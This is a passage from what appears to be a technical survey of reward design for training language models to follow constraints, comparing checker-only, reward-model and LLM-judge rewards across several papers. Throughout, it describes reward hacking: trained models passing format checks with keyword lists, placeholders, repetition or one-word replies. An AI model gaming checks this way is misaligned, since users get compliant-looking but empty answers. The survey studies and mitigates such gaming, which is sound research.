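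The multiplier keeps rising until the pass rate reaches the target, regardless of which kind of response passes. If honest answers can pass only 60% of the time and the target is 80%, the multiplier will eventually be large enough to reward the model for making up the difference with keyword lists. A developer could instead maximise the pass rate subject to a floor on average quality. That would guard against empty answers more directly, but a model could still meet the floor by giving excellent answers to easy prompts and keyword lists to hard ones.

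*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for any fixed λ the method is a weighted sum. Learning λ only searches for the weight, so it can't reward anything that some weighted sum wouldn't. In the safety paper *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose while the model exceeded its limit on harm and fell once the model was under it. Loosening the limit made the model more helpful and less harmless, and the paper settled on 1.495 as a good balance. The developer still has to choose a number by hand, although a pass rate is easier to think about than a weight. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) similarly object that constrained methods move the difficulty of designing a reward into choosing constraints and weights.

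GRPO's normalisation causes a problem here too. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if the rewards are added before normalisation, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of every other term, because they share a denominator. It standardises the advantages separately before combining them, and reports that this is more stable. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so wouldn't preserve the gradient of the constrained problem. It also keeps a separate multiplier for each spending budget. With word counts and formats, a developer could keep one for each type of constraint, so that a hard type didn't raise the multiplier for easy ones.

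*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the theoretical guarantees for the learned multiplier hold only on average, and that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't possible. It instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected cost is over the limit.

The method can also limit the quality score itself. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) look for the point where a higher reward-model score stops bringing better answers, then train toward that score and no higher. Finding that point takes a trial run and a more trusted score to compare against, which a developer may not have.

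### A Bayesian argument for the second score

The rules so far take it for granted that the reward needs a quality term. Yoon and colleagues derive one from probability theory. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y the response. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response to the full prompt is proportional to the product of two others:

$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

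The factor left out is the same for every response, so the most probable response is the one that maximises

$$\log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term is high for responses that satisfy the constraint, and the checker's verdict is a proxy for it. The second is high for responses that would be likely replies to the request without the constraint. Checker-only training (IF-RLVR) does not reward the second term, so it can favour compliant text that nobody would write in reply to the request.

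For a hard constraint, the first term's probability is most naturally read as 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. The formula then acts as a gate, with likelihood in place of the quality score. It rules out every possible reply that fails and ranks the rest by likelihood. It gives no partial credit, because missing one constraint makes the probability 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The actual reward averages the verdicts instead, which allows partial credit.

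The argument also depends on likely replies being good ones. This is plausible when the alternative is a list of keywords, but among sensible replies the most likely may be the blandest. Yoon and colleagues take the probabilities from the base policy, so if that model is weak, replies are scored by how likely a weak model is to write them. When they rewarded likelihood directly, the model learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

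A less obvious problem is that Bayes' rule uses the probability of the whole response, which falls with every added token. In the relativistic-speed example from the previous section, the base policy wrote about 124 words and the checker-trained model 23. Counting one token per word, their total log-probabilities are about −155 and −116. If both responses pass the check, the formula gives the nearly empty one the higher score. Yoon and colleagues avoid this by averaging over tokens, which is sensible, but the derivation uses the total.

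IF-RLVR also doesn't drop likelihood altogether, because GRPO normally includes a penalty for drifting from the base policy. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) gives the optimal policy for a constrained objective with such a penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, g(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

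Here π_ref is the base policy, r the reward, g the constraint score and β the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms gives a likelihood term plus reward terms, much like the Bayesian sum. In IF-RLVR, though, the base policy sees the constraint as well as the request, and β is small. Yoon and colleagues used 0.001, at which a reward difference of 1 offsets a difference of 1,000 in total log probability (ignoring GRPO's rescaling). That is enough to favor almost any short response that games the reward, even if the base policy would be very unlikely to produce it.

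Raising β doesn't solve the problem. At β = 0.05, the small model kept its original Response Quality of 3.98, but its Constraint Satisfaction rose only from 22.2 to 23.0. A base policy that seldom obeys a constraint gives low probability to genuine compliance as well as to shortcuts, so a strong penalty for departing from that policy suppresses both.

### When a proxy reward can't be gamed

Every rule above is a proxy, a reward that stands in for what the user wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

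They prove that a proxy is almost never unhackable. If the possible policies include every way of mixing actions at random, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The same holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but any particular proxy may still be hackable.

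Suppose the true values of the four responses are 1 for B, 0.6 for C, 0.1 for A and 0 for D. The check alone is hackable because it ranks A above C. The sum V + 2S ranks the four responses correctly, but it can still rank policies wrongly, because a language model samples its responses. A policy that always writes A, a keyword list, scores 1.6 on the sum and has a true value of 0.1. A policy that writes B half the time and D the other half scores only 1.5 but has a true value of 0.5.

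Skalse and colleagues also consider what a proxy can leave out. In their example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning two of them is unhackable if the robot can't partly clean a room. A reward for cleaning only one is hackable, because it scores cleaning that room above cleaning the other two. Roughly, the omitted parts must matter no more in total than any single part the reward includes. A constraint checker usually fails this test badly, because it omits the quality of the answer, which for most requests matters far more than the word count.

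A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks just one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, even if training would never reach those policies. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice. The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking for any realistic checker, judge or combination of the two, but it doesn't help a developer choose between them.

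Laidlaw and colleagues use a looser definition that does allow comparisons. A proxy only has to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's own outputs, and hacking means ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy. If the base policy writes the four responses equally often, the correlation with the true values above is 0.31 for the check alone, 0.69 for the product V × S, and 0.73 for the sum V + S.

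They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, measured in standard deviations:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here r is the correlation, and χ² measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy, giving heavy weight to outputs the base policy rarely produced. If the proxy has risen by one standard deviation and χ² is 1.5, the bound is negative with the check alone, so the true reward may have fallen, but with V + S the bound is about +0.2, which guarantees an improvement.

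A better correlation can't make up for unlimited drift. If the base policy writes keyword lists 1% of the time and the trained one writes them half the time, χ² is at least 24. Even with V + S, the proxy would have to rise by more than three standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues tested drift penalties on a language model trained against a small reward model, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94, and the best version of the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

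## Training runs that add a reward model or judge score

Of the gated rules compared so far, only the one with a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 discouraged the keyword list. Pyatkin and colleagues proposed that rule after seeing responses like the flower-shop one, and trained a model with it. Two later groups replaced the reward model with an LLM judge. One group's judge can cancel the whole reward, while the other's controls a small bonus.

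### A reward model with a cut-off

The rule of Pyatkin and colleagues has three cases, where V is the checker reward and S the reward model's score:

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

S comes from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, an openly available reward model with 8 billion parameters. A reward model's scores have no fixed scale. Pyatkin and colleagues chose 7 as the threshold because this model's scores averaged about 7 over a large set of examples. A response that passes some of the checks therefore earns the bonus if the reward model scores it above average.

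Training started from Tulu 3 8B after DPO, the same checkpoint used for the checker-only run. The table also includes scores for the final Tulu 3 model, whose reinforcement learning combined mathematics and constraints.

| Training after DPO | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checkers alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checkers and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |
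| Mathematics and constraints (Tulu 3) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |

Training with checkers alone lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by 12.2 points, and the combined reward recovered 10.3 of them, or 84%. However, the combined reward also lost 55% of the IFEval gain and 76% of the IFBench gain. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the combined model as slightly worse at following instructions, which is fair for IFEval but not for IFBench. The remaining 4.5-point gain on IFBench is about 14 of its 300 prompts, and a single score near 30% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the combined model may be no better than its base policy at constraints it has never seen. It scores only 1.1 points higher than the finished Tulu 3 model, which reached its score without a reward model.

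The two runs differed in more than the reward, though. The combined run sampled 8 responses per prompt, and its scores come from step 1,100. The standard set-up sampled 16, and Pyatkin and colleagues say 2,000 steps of training typically take a day. Smaller groups of responses are less likely to include a rare success. If a model meets a constraint 5% of the time, 56% of groups of 16 will include at least one pass, against 34% of groups of 8. Halving the group would therefore hurt most on hard constraints, and stopping early might too.

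The choice of training prompts can also change the IFBench score substantially. To compare GRPO with DPO, Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same base policy on a separate set of 31,751 prompts, using checkers alone. That model scored 89.65 on IFEval but only 30.6 on IFBench. The 30.6 is a strict score and the 44.6 may be a loose one, so the two may not be fully comparable. Still, a checker-only run can finish near 30, so a fair estimate of how much the reward model lowered the score would need a checker-only run with the same prompts, group size and number of steps.

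Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts. On both benchmarks, GPT-4.1 rated the base policy's responses above those of the checker-only model, although the checker-only model passed more of the checks. The paper reports no such ratings for the combined model. The combined model's better AlpacaEval score shows that it kept its ability to answer ordinary requests, but does not show whether it still writes keyword lists when a prompt asks for keywords.

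### How much a constraint is worth

The effect of the +1 and −0.5 depends on the size of V, but Pyatkin and colleagues don't give the multipliers and weights they used to compute it. The table shows the final reward on a prompt with four constraints under two plausible choices, where V is either the fraction of constraints met (at most 1) or the number met (at most 4).

| Constraints met | V as a share, S above 7 | V as a share, S at most 7 | V as a count, S above 7 | V as a count, S at most 7 |
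|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

If V is the share of four constraints met, a response with a low quality score gets a lower reward for meeting one constraint than for meeting none, and the same reward for meeting two as for meeting none. Suppose all the responses in a group score below 7 for quality, and they meet 0, 1, 2 and 4 constraints. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.23, −1.15, −0.23 and +1.61, so the response that meets one constraint is penalized most. If V is a count, the advantages are −1.03, −0.65, +0.09 and +1.59, which rise with the number of constraints met, as a developer would want.

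This could happen often, because the cut-off is the same for every prompt. Reward-model scores also depend on the request, and on some requests no response from an 8-billion-parameter model will reach 7. On those prompts the reward model can't separate better answers from worse ones, and the penalty only changes how much reward partial compliance earns.

A larger multiplier would instead make constraints outweigh quality. If each constraint were worth 10 points, the quality score would change the reward by only 1.5, so it would matter mainly between responses that met the same number of constraints.

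Ai2 states in the documentation for its training code that reward scale is irrelevant in GRPO. This is true when a developer multiplies the whole reward by a constant, but not when they scale only V and the bonus and penalty are fixed numbers.

According to the same documentation, the code skips any prompt on which all responses pass or all fail. With the reward model added, the code also trains on prompts where all responses pass, if some score above 7 and others don't. It still skips prompts where all responses fail, because a failed response gets V whatever its quality.

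### A judge that can veto the reward

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave the quality signal more influence over the reward in *IFDecorator*. They added a step called IntentCheck, in which an LLM judge identifies what the user wants from an instruction and scores the response 1 if it fully delivers that and 0 otherwise. A response earns a reward of 1 only if it passes IntentCheck, every script that checks a hard constraint, and every LLM-judged question about the soft constraints. Otherwise it earns 0.

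Their example is a request for a blog post title inside double angle brackets. A script that checks only for matching brackets will accept the word "title" in brackets, so the model learns to write that. IntentCheck should reject this response, which reduces its reward to 0. In the earlier group of four responses, this rule would reward only the full answer that meets the constraint, giving it an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. The keyword list would no longer score higher than the off-topic reply, but the good answer that misses the constraint would get no credit for its quality.

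Such a strict rule produces many groups in which nothing passes, so Guo and colleagues chose their training prompts by difficulty. They took about 21,000 instructions from public datasets and had a language model add constraints over five rounds. In round n they also attached up to 3n constraints of the IFEval types. After each round, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, answered every instruction eight times. They kept an instruction if at least one answer passed and no more than half did. This left 7,324 instructions, and they discarded another 10,772 for which no answer ever passed. After removing mathematics, code and reasoning tasks, which their checks weren't designed for, they had 3,625 for training and 200 for validation.

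They then trained four models with GRPO, using five responses per prompt, no penalty for drifting from the base policy, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the judge. On IFEval, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rose from 72.64 to 83.73, and the 32B model rose from 79.48 to 87.43. The training prompts used IFEval's constraint types, so FollowBench is a better test of general skill. It consists of open-ended instructions with one to five constraints, and GPT-4o grades the responses. The share of responses meeting every constraint on FollowBench rose from 52.01% to 56.08% for the 7B model and from 62.61% to 66.76% for the 32B model.

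The models kept most of their other abilities, and each model's average over 12 general benchmarks moved by about a point or less. Some individual scores changed more. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 67.94 to 58.74 on a set of hard reasoning tasks and from 83.70 to 79.30 on school mathematics, but it gained almost ten points on graduate-level science questions.

The table gives the variations on the 7-billion-parameter model. Each line changes one thing in the full method.

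| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | Average of general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.64 | 66.95 |
| Full method, 32B judge | 83.73 | 67.18 |
| 7B judge | 81.89 | 64.70 |
| One broad question for soft constraints instead of a checklist | 79.48 | 64.03 |
| No filter for overly hard prompts | 79.11 | 66.51 |
| No filter for mathematics, logic and code | 79.30 | 62.40 |
| Drift penalty of 0.005 | 82.62 | 65.88 |

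The 4.62-point drop without the difficulty filter is consistent with all-or-nothing rewards, under which the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all fail. The checklist result is more useful to a developer designing a quality score. Asking the judge one broad question instead of a checklist lowered the model's IFEval score by 4.25 points and its general benchmark scores by more than 3, about as much as removing either filter. Several narrow questions are probably easier for a judge to answer correctly and harder for a model to satisfy with one trick, though Guo and colleagues didn't test which of these explains the result.

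### Counting shortcuts without rewarding their absence

To measure gaming directly, Guo and colleagues wrote what they call trip wires, which are instructions that invite a known shortcut. A simple rule then tests whether the response took it. The rules look for four habits:

- copying a placeholder, such as "[name]", instead of filling it in
- filling a list with dummy entries
- repeating a character or word to reach a required length
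- copying section markers without writing the sections

The hack rate is the share of trip-wire instructions on which the response shows at least one of these habits. The results never enter the reward, so training does not reward the model for avoiding the rules. If the rate falls, the model is taking these shortcuts less often for some other reason.

When Guo and colleagues trained on checker scripts alone, the hack rate peaked at 65.74%. With IntentCheck, they report that it fell from 14.53% to 7.60%. It is unclear where the 14.53% comes from. It is far below the peak for scripts alone, so it may belong to the untrained model or to a run that kept some of the judge's other questions. Either way, 7.60% is a large improvement on 65.74%. When they removed IntentCheck, a penalty for drifting from the base policy didn't prevent high hack rates. This agrees with Yoon and colleagues' finding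 that such a penalty reduces compliance along with the shortcuts.

Guo and colleagues' model scored 90.0 on IFEval when trained without IntentCheck. The four models they trained with it scored 87.43 or lower, so the check reduced IFEval performance by at least about 2.6 points.

The choice of judge affected the hack rate less than it affected other scores. The hack rate still fell sharply when IntentCheck used the 7-billion-parameter model as its judge, and the 32-billion-parameter model was only marginally better. Copying a placeholder is an obvious failure that even a small model can probably spot.

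Trip wires catch only the shortcuts someone has thought of. None of the four rules would flag the one-word reply "config" to a request to explain some code, because it isn't a placeholder, a dummy list, a repetition or a section marker. A model that learned to write plausible but empty paragraphs would also get a hack rate of zero. The rate is best read as a lower limit on gaming, and it would need to be paired with a grade for answer quality. Guo and colleagues also didn't measure scores on IFBench, so their runs can't show whether IntentCheck lowers performance on unfamiliar constraints.

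### Small bonuses from a judge

Yoon and colleagues tested judges as a comparison for their own method, which rewards likely text. They adapted the rule of Pyatkin and colleagues, dropping the penalty and shrinking the bonus to 0.1:

$$r = V + 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,V > 0 \text{ and } S > \tau\,]$$

V is the share of constraints met, and S is the judge's grade from 1 to 10. The cut-off τ is the judge's mean grade over the training examples, to adjust for some judges grading more generously than others. Since grades are whole numbers, a response needs at least an 8 to exceed any cut-off from 7 to just under 8.

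For each model, they tried both the base policy and Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, as the judge. The table gives the scores on IFBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol graded Response Quality.

| Model | Judge | Constraint Satisfaction | Response Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Base policy | 28.11 | 4.64 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.89 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking) | Base policy | 39.33 | 5.23 |
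| Qwen3-4B (thinking) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.00 | 5.32 |

"Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before its answer. Yoon and colleagues chart these two models' scores before training and after checker-only training but don't give the exact numbers. Across their five model settings, average Response Quality fell from 4.51 before training to 2.96 after training on checkers alone, so a judge bonus seems to prevent this drop.

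However, Response Quality overstates the benefit of the judge bonus, because the judges used in training and testing follow the same instructions. The two judges are different models, but a model that learned to score well with the first would have an advantage with the second.

Yoon and colleagues also report scores on tests further from the training signal. The Utility category of ComplexBench, a benchmark of instructions with several linked requirements, measures whether answers are useful and factually correct. FollowBench tests more strictly whether a response meets all its constraints, including soft ones.

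| Reward | Tulu 3 8B, Utility | Tulu 3 8B, FollowBench | Qwen3-4B, Utility | Qwen3-4B, FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.89 | 65.27 | 63.27 | 67.70 |
| Checkers alone | 49.99 | 58.85 | 62.60 | 68.90 |
| Bonus, base policy as judge | 57.69 | 60.28 | 61.90 | 69.96 |
| Bonus, Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 55.73 | 63.26 | 62.94 | 66.05 |

Checker-only training lowered Tulu's Utility by almost 9 points, and adding a judge bonus recovered 64% to 87% of that loss. Part of the improvement is real, because the Utility score doesn't come from the prompt used in training. Checker-only training lowered Qwen3-4B's Utility by less than a point, which left little for a judge bonus to recover.

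### Did the stronger judge help?

The stronger judge gave higher Response Quality scores than the weaker one for both Tulu (5.43 against 4.64) and, by a small margin, Qwen3-4B (5.32 against 5.23). On Constraint Satisfaction, Tulu scored 1.2 points lower with the stronger judge and Qwen3-4B scored 1.7 points higher, differences of four or five prompts out of 300. Yoon and colleagues give a spread for every score, but it comes from testing the same trained model three times, and a second training run could differ by more.

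The results on the other benchmarks are also inconclusive. Yoon and colleagues report nine scores for each model on ComplexBench, FollowBench and AdvancedIF, a benchmark with criteria written by experts. The stronger judge did better than the base policy's judgement on 11 of the 18 scores, but the pattern reversed between models. For Tulu, it did better on all three FollowBench scores and worse on both AdvancedIF scores. For Qwen3-4B, it did worse on two of the three FollowBench scores and better on both AdvancedIF scores.

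Tulu's Utility is the least favorable result for the stronger judge. Training with Qwen3-30B-A3B gave Tulu the higher Response Quality but the lower Utility, 55.73 against 57.69. One would expect this if the model had partly learned to produce what the grading prompt rewards, although a 2-point gap from one training run is weak evidence.

Guo and colleagues found a clearer benefit from a bigger judge. Increasing its size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised scores by 1.84 points on IFEval and 2.48 on the general benchmarks. Their judge also checked whether the response met the soft constraints, and a wrong "no" removed the whole reward, whereas a wrong grade in the runs of Yoon and colleagues changed the reward by at most 0.1. It makes sense that judge strength matters more when the judge has more control over the reward.

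Using a judge also requires more computing. Yoon and colleagues trained Tulu for four passes over 95,373 prompts with eight responses each, or about 3 million responses to grade, somewhat fewer if the code skips those that fail every check. Guo and colleagues used eight GPUs to train their smaller models and eight more to run the judge. Using the model being trained as its own judge avoids storing a second network, but the model still has to generate the grades.

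### Where the constraint gain went

Pyatkin and colleagues started from Tulu 3 8B after DPO, as did Yoon and colleagues in one set of runs, so their results can be roughly compared. On IFBench, the model scored 25.5 before training and 44.6 after training on checkers alone. It scored 30 with the reward model added, 28.1 with its own judgement as a bonus, and 26.9 with the stronger judge. The two groups sampled and scored responses differently, so small differences are not meaningful, but all three quality signals removed most of the gain from training on checkers alone.

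The size of the quality bonus doesn't explain this. Pyatkin and colleagues' rule adds or subtracts 1.5 points depending on a response's quality, while Yoon and colleagues' rule uses a bonus of 0.1. The two rules still gave about the same results, probably because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses.

Most of the 19-point gain may have come from responses that had abandoned the request, so any quality signal would remove them. Alternatively, the reward model and the judges may have penalised responses that followed the constraint and still answered the request. If a judge that can't see the constraint gives a careful answer a 3 for its odd wording, that answer misses the bonus, just as a keyword list would.

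The types of constraint fit both explanations. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tulu on checkers alone, the pass rate rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on IFBench's word-level constraints but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on its counting constraints. Word-level constraints include rules such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Yoon and colleagues found that checker-only training produced its largest gains on these constraints, along with the largest losses in quality and much shorter responses. They interpret this as gaming, which the shorter responses support, but following such rules also makes an honest answer worse.

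A run that showed the judge both the request and the constraints would help separate the two. IntentCheck comes closest, because its judge works from the instruction itself. It lowered IFEval scores by as little as 2.6 points. But IFEval's constraints are milder than IFBench's, and Guo and colleagues trained on them, so the small drop may not carry over.

None of the three groups compared different cut-offs. Both bonus rules set theirs at an average score, which is 7 for the reward model and the judge's mean grade for Yoon and colleagues. Because the cut-off is fixed, more responses pass it as the model improves, and the bonus stops separating good answers from excellent ones. A higher cut-off would keep separating them for longer, but it would also leave most early responses without a bonus, including honest ones.

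The weight of the quality score has been studied almost as little. Yoon and colleagues varied the size of the bonus for likely text but not for a judge's score. Guo and colleagues cancelled the whole reward when the judge answered "no" and didn't try a smaller penalty.

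## Training runs that reward the requested content or a plausible answer

The reward model, the 1-to-10 judges and IntentCheck each return a single verdict on the whole response. Some researchers instead add the requested content to the list of requirements, so a judge checks it alongside word counts and formats. Yoon and colleagues use no judge and measure how likely the response would be as a reply to the request alone.

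### Code checks averaged with judged constraints

*VerIF*, first released in June 2025, builds its training prompts backwards from existing answers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reads an answer from a public dataset and lists conditions the answer already meets, such as a simple and friendly tone. A script adds a length requirement based on the answer's actual length, and the training prompt combines these constraints with the original request. Each prompt should therefore have at least one sensible answer that satisfies every constraint, whereas a prompt with randomly chosen constraints may have none.

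The 22,000 prompts average 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints are soft. Code checks the hard constraints, which cover length, format and keywords, and returns 1 only if the response meets them all. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, checks all the soft constraints in one pass and returns 1 only if the response meets them all. The reward is the average of the two scores, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Hard constraints determine half of the reward although they make up less than a quarter of the list. A string of keywords that passes the code checks but fails the soft constraints earns 0.5, the same as a friendly, accurate explanation that meets every soft constraint but is ten words too short.

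VerIF trained Tulu 3 from its supervised checkpoint (before DPO), then repeated the run with parts of the reward removed. In the table, Multi-IF is a multilingual, multi-turn test, scored here on the third turn, and CFBench covers a broad range of constraint types.

| Reward in training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 32.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 42.0 |
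| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 32.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 39.0 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 38.0 |

Training with code checks alone did not change the CFBench score. More surprisingly, it led to a lower IFEval score than training with a judge that scored only the soft constraints, although code can check every constraint in IFEval. The training data probably explain this, since the prompts average only about 1.4 hard constraints each, drawn from three kinds, and the reward grew little in the code-only run. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a later Tulu 3 checkpoint on prompts built around hard constraints, checkers alone added 11 points on IFEval. The code-only result here is therefore weak evidence about checkers in general.

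A judge that scored every constraint came within three points of the full method on all three tests. The reward also rose much further in the judge-only runs than in the code-only run, and the researchers suspect that the model found the judge easier to fit or hack. The CFBench scores also call for some caution because they are far higher in the June 2025 version (72.0 for the full method), where the model trained only on soft constraints beat the full method by a point. The code-only model still did worst in that version, four points below the untrained model.

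None of these tests measures how well the model answers requests that carry constraints. AlpacaEval 2 comes closest, and on it the full method raised Tulu 3 from 7.9 to 22.0. The run with checkers alone in the previous section lost 12 points, but it started from a DPO checkpoint, which had much less room to improve than the supervised checkpoint used here. A second model, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fell from 16.6 to 15.5. *VerIF* gives no AlpacaEval scores for the reduced rewards, so it isn't clear how much of Tulu's gain came from the judged constraints.

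Grading also took about 80% of each training step, with eight GPUs serving QwQ-32B as the judge. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts. The smaller judge ran on one GPU, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval, 4.5 points lower than with QwQ-32B but 3.1 higher than with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Checking several constraints in a single pass takes step-by-step reasoning, which may be why Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, did badly at it.

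### Requested content inside the reward

Goldstein and colleagues at AI21 Labs made content a requirement in their training set, LIFT-Train. Each prompt asks for a document on a topic, and most prompts include an outline with constraints on individual sections. One prompt asks for a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships. Its history section must trace the tournament's origins, discuss its significance for the sport worldwide, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. Code checks the language and how often "tournament" appears. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, judges the two content requirements separately, each time given only that section's text.

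Goldstein and colleagues object to the general reward model of Pyatkin and colleagues because its score mixes up obeying the constraints with doing the task. Their own reward for a document with an outline is

$$r = 0.1 \cdot \mathrm{mean}(\text{structure}) + 0.9 \cdot \mathrm{mean}(\text{everything else})$$

Structure makes up 10% of the reward and requires that the title match the outline and that each section contain at least one paragraph. The other 90% covers content, but also includes the code checks on language, letter case, emoji and keywords.

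The share of the reward that is judged can be roughly estimated from the settings for generating the prompts. For each section it selects, the generator draws at least one code-checked constraint and at least one judged constraint, up to a maximum for each type. The two maximums are equal in eight of the ten prompt sets. In the other two, the maximum is three for code-checked constraints and two for judged ones. If each allowed number is equally likely, judged requirements make up 43% to 50% of the body score, or about 39% to 45% of the whole reward. The true share may be lower in the densest sets, because the generator offers at most two content requirements per section and adds judged tables, lists or code only where they suit the topic. Prompts without an outline have no structure score, so the judged share of their reward could reach half.

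Goldstein and colleagues seem to overstate the penalty when they write that a response scores close to zero if it meets every formatting constraint without drafting a meaningful document. If half the body constraints are judged and the other half are checked by code, a document stuffed with keywords that passes every code check and fails every judged constraint earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

Still, the design only needs to rank the keyword document below an honest one. An honest document that covers all the requested content but fails half of the code checks scores 0.775. Without the judged requirements, it would score 0.55 and the keyword document would score 1.00. With an even split, a document with all the content scores higher than the keyword document if it passes even one code check.

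### LIFT-Train against checkers alone

Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on LIFT-Train and, for comparison, on IFTrain with checkers alone. On IFTrain, the reward reached its maximum by step 180, while the median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and then to 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of responses scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appears more than four times, the model replied "China" and received full marks. On LIFT-Train, the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no response with fewer than 30 words scored at least 0.8.

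The table shows scores at step 180, converted to percentages.

| Benchmark | Before training | IFTrain, checkers alone | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

The 40-point gain on LIFT-Bench is not very informative because, although the topics don't overlap, the same generator wrote the training and test prompts and the same scoring rule graded both. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are better tests because neither training set copies them. LIFT-Train raised scores on them by 0.9 and 0.3 points, while IFTrain lowered them by 1.8 and 0.8. These results favour LIFT-Train, but with only one run per training set, differences this small could easily be noise.

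LIFT-Train also barely improved the model's ability to follow unfamiliar hard constraints. On IFBench, the model gained about two prompts out of 300, compared with 48 when trained with checkers alone. Some of those 48 are probably answers like "China", but a developer who needs a model to obey odd formats would not get that from LIFT-Train.

The difference in length is hard to interpret. The same untrained model started at 114 words in one run and above 389 in the other, so the two medians must come from different prompts. A 20-word document can't fill an outline with several sections, so the task protects against very short documents regardless of the judge.

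Goldstein and colleagues ran a control for this. They trained on a version with flat prompts, which have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole response, as IFTrain does, but keep the judged content in the reward. They report healthy training with no collapse in length. This makes the outline an unlikely explanation, but three differences remain:

- The flat prompts still ask for a document on a Wikipedia topic, while IFTrain uses requests from real chat logs, many of which have short answers.
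- The code-checked constraints are milder. Writing in Spanish or using a word three times doesn't favour a one-word reply, whereas a ban on repeating words does.
- LIFT-Train gives partial credit. In their IFTrain run, a response earned 1 if it met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise.

A run on the same LIFT-Train prompts with the judged requirements removed from the reward would settle most of this, but none of the paper's training mixtures does that. One mixture adds IFBench-style constraints to the pool. Training on it gave about the same overall LIFT-Bench score as training on the others, which is little evidence about stubs.

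The mixtures do show that the skill transfers between prompt formats. Before training, Qwen3-32B scored 60.4 on the flat tests and 69.1 on the structured ones. Training only on structured prompts brought the flat score to 80.5, and training only on flat prompts brought the structured score to 79.8. Training on both gave 89.6 and 91.9.

### Rubric rewards

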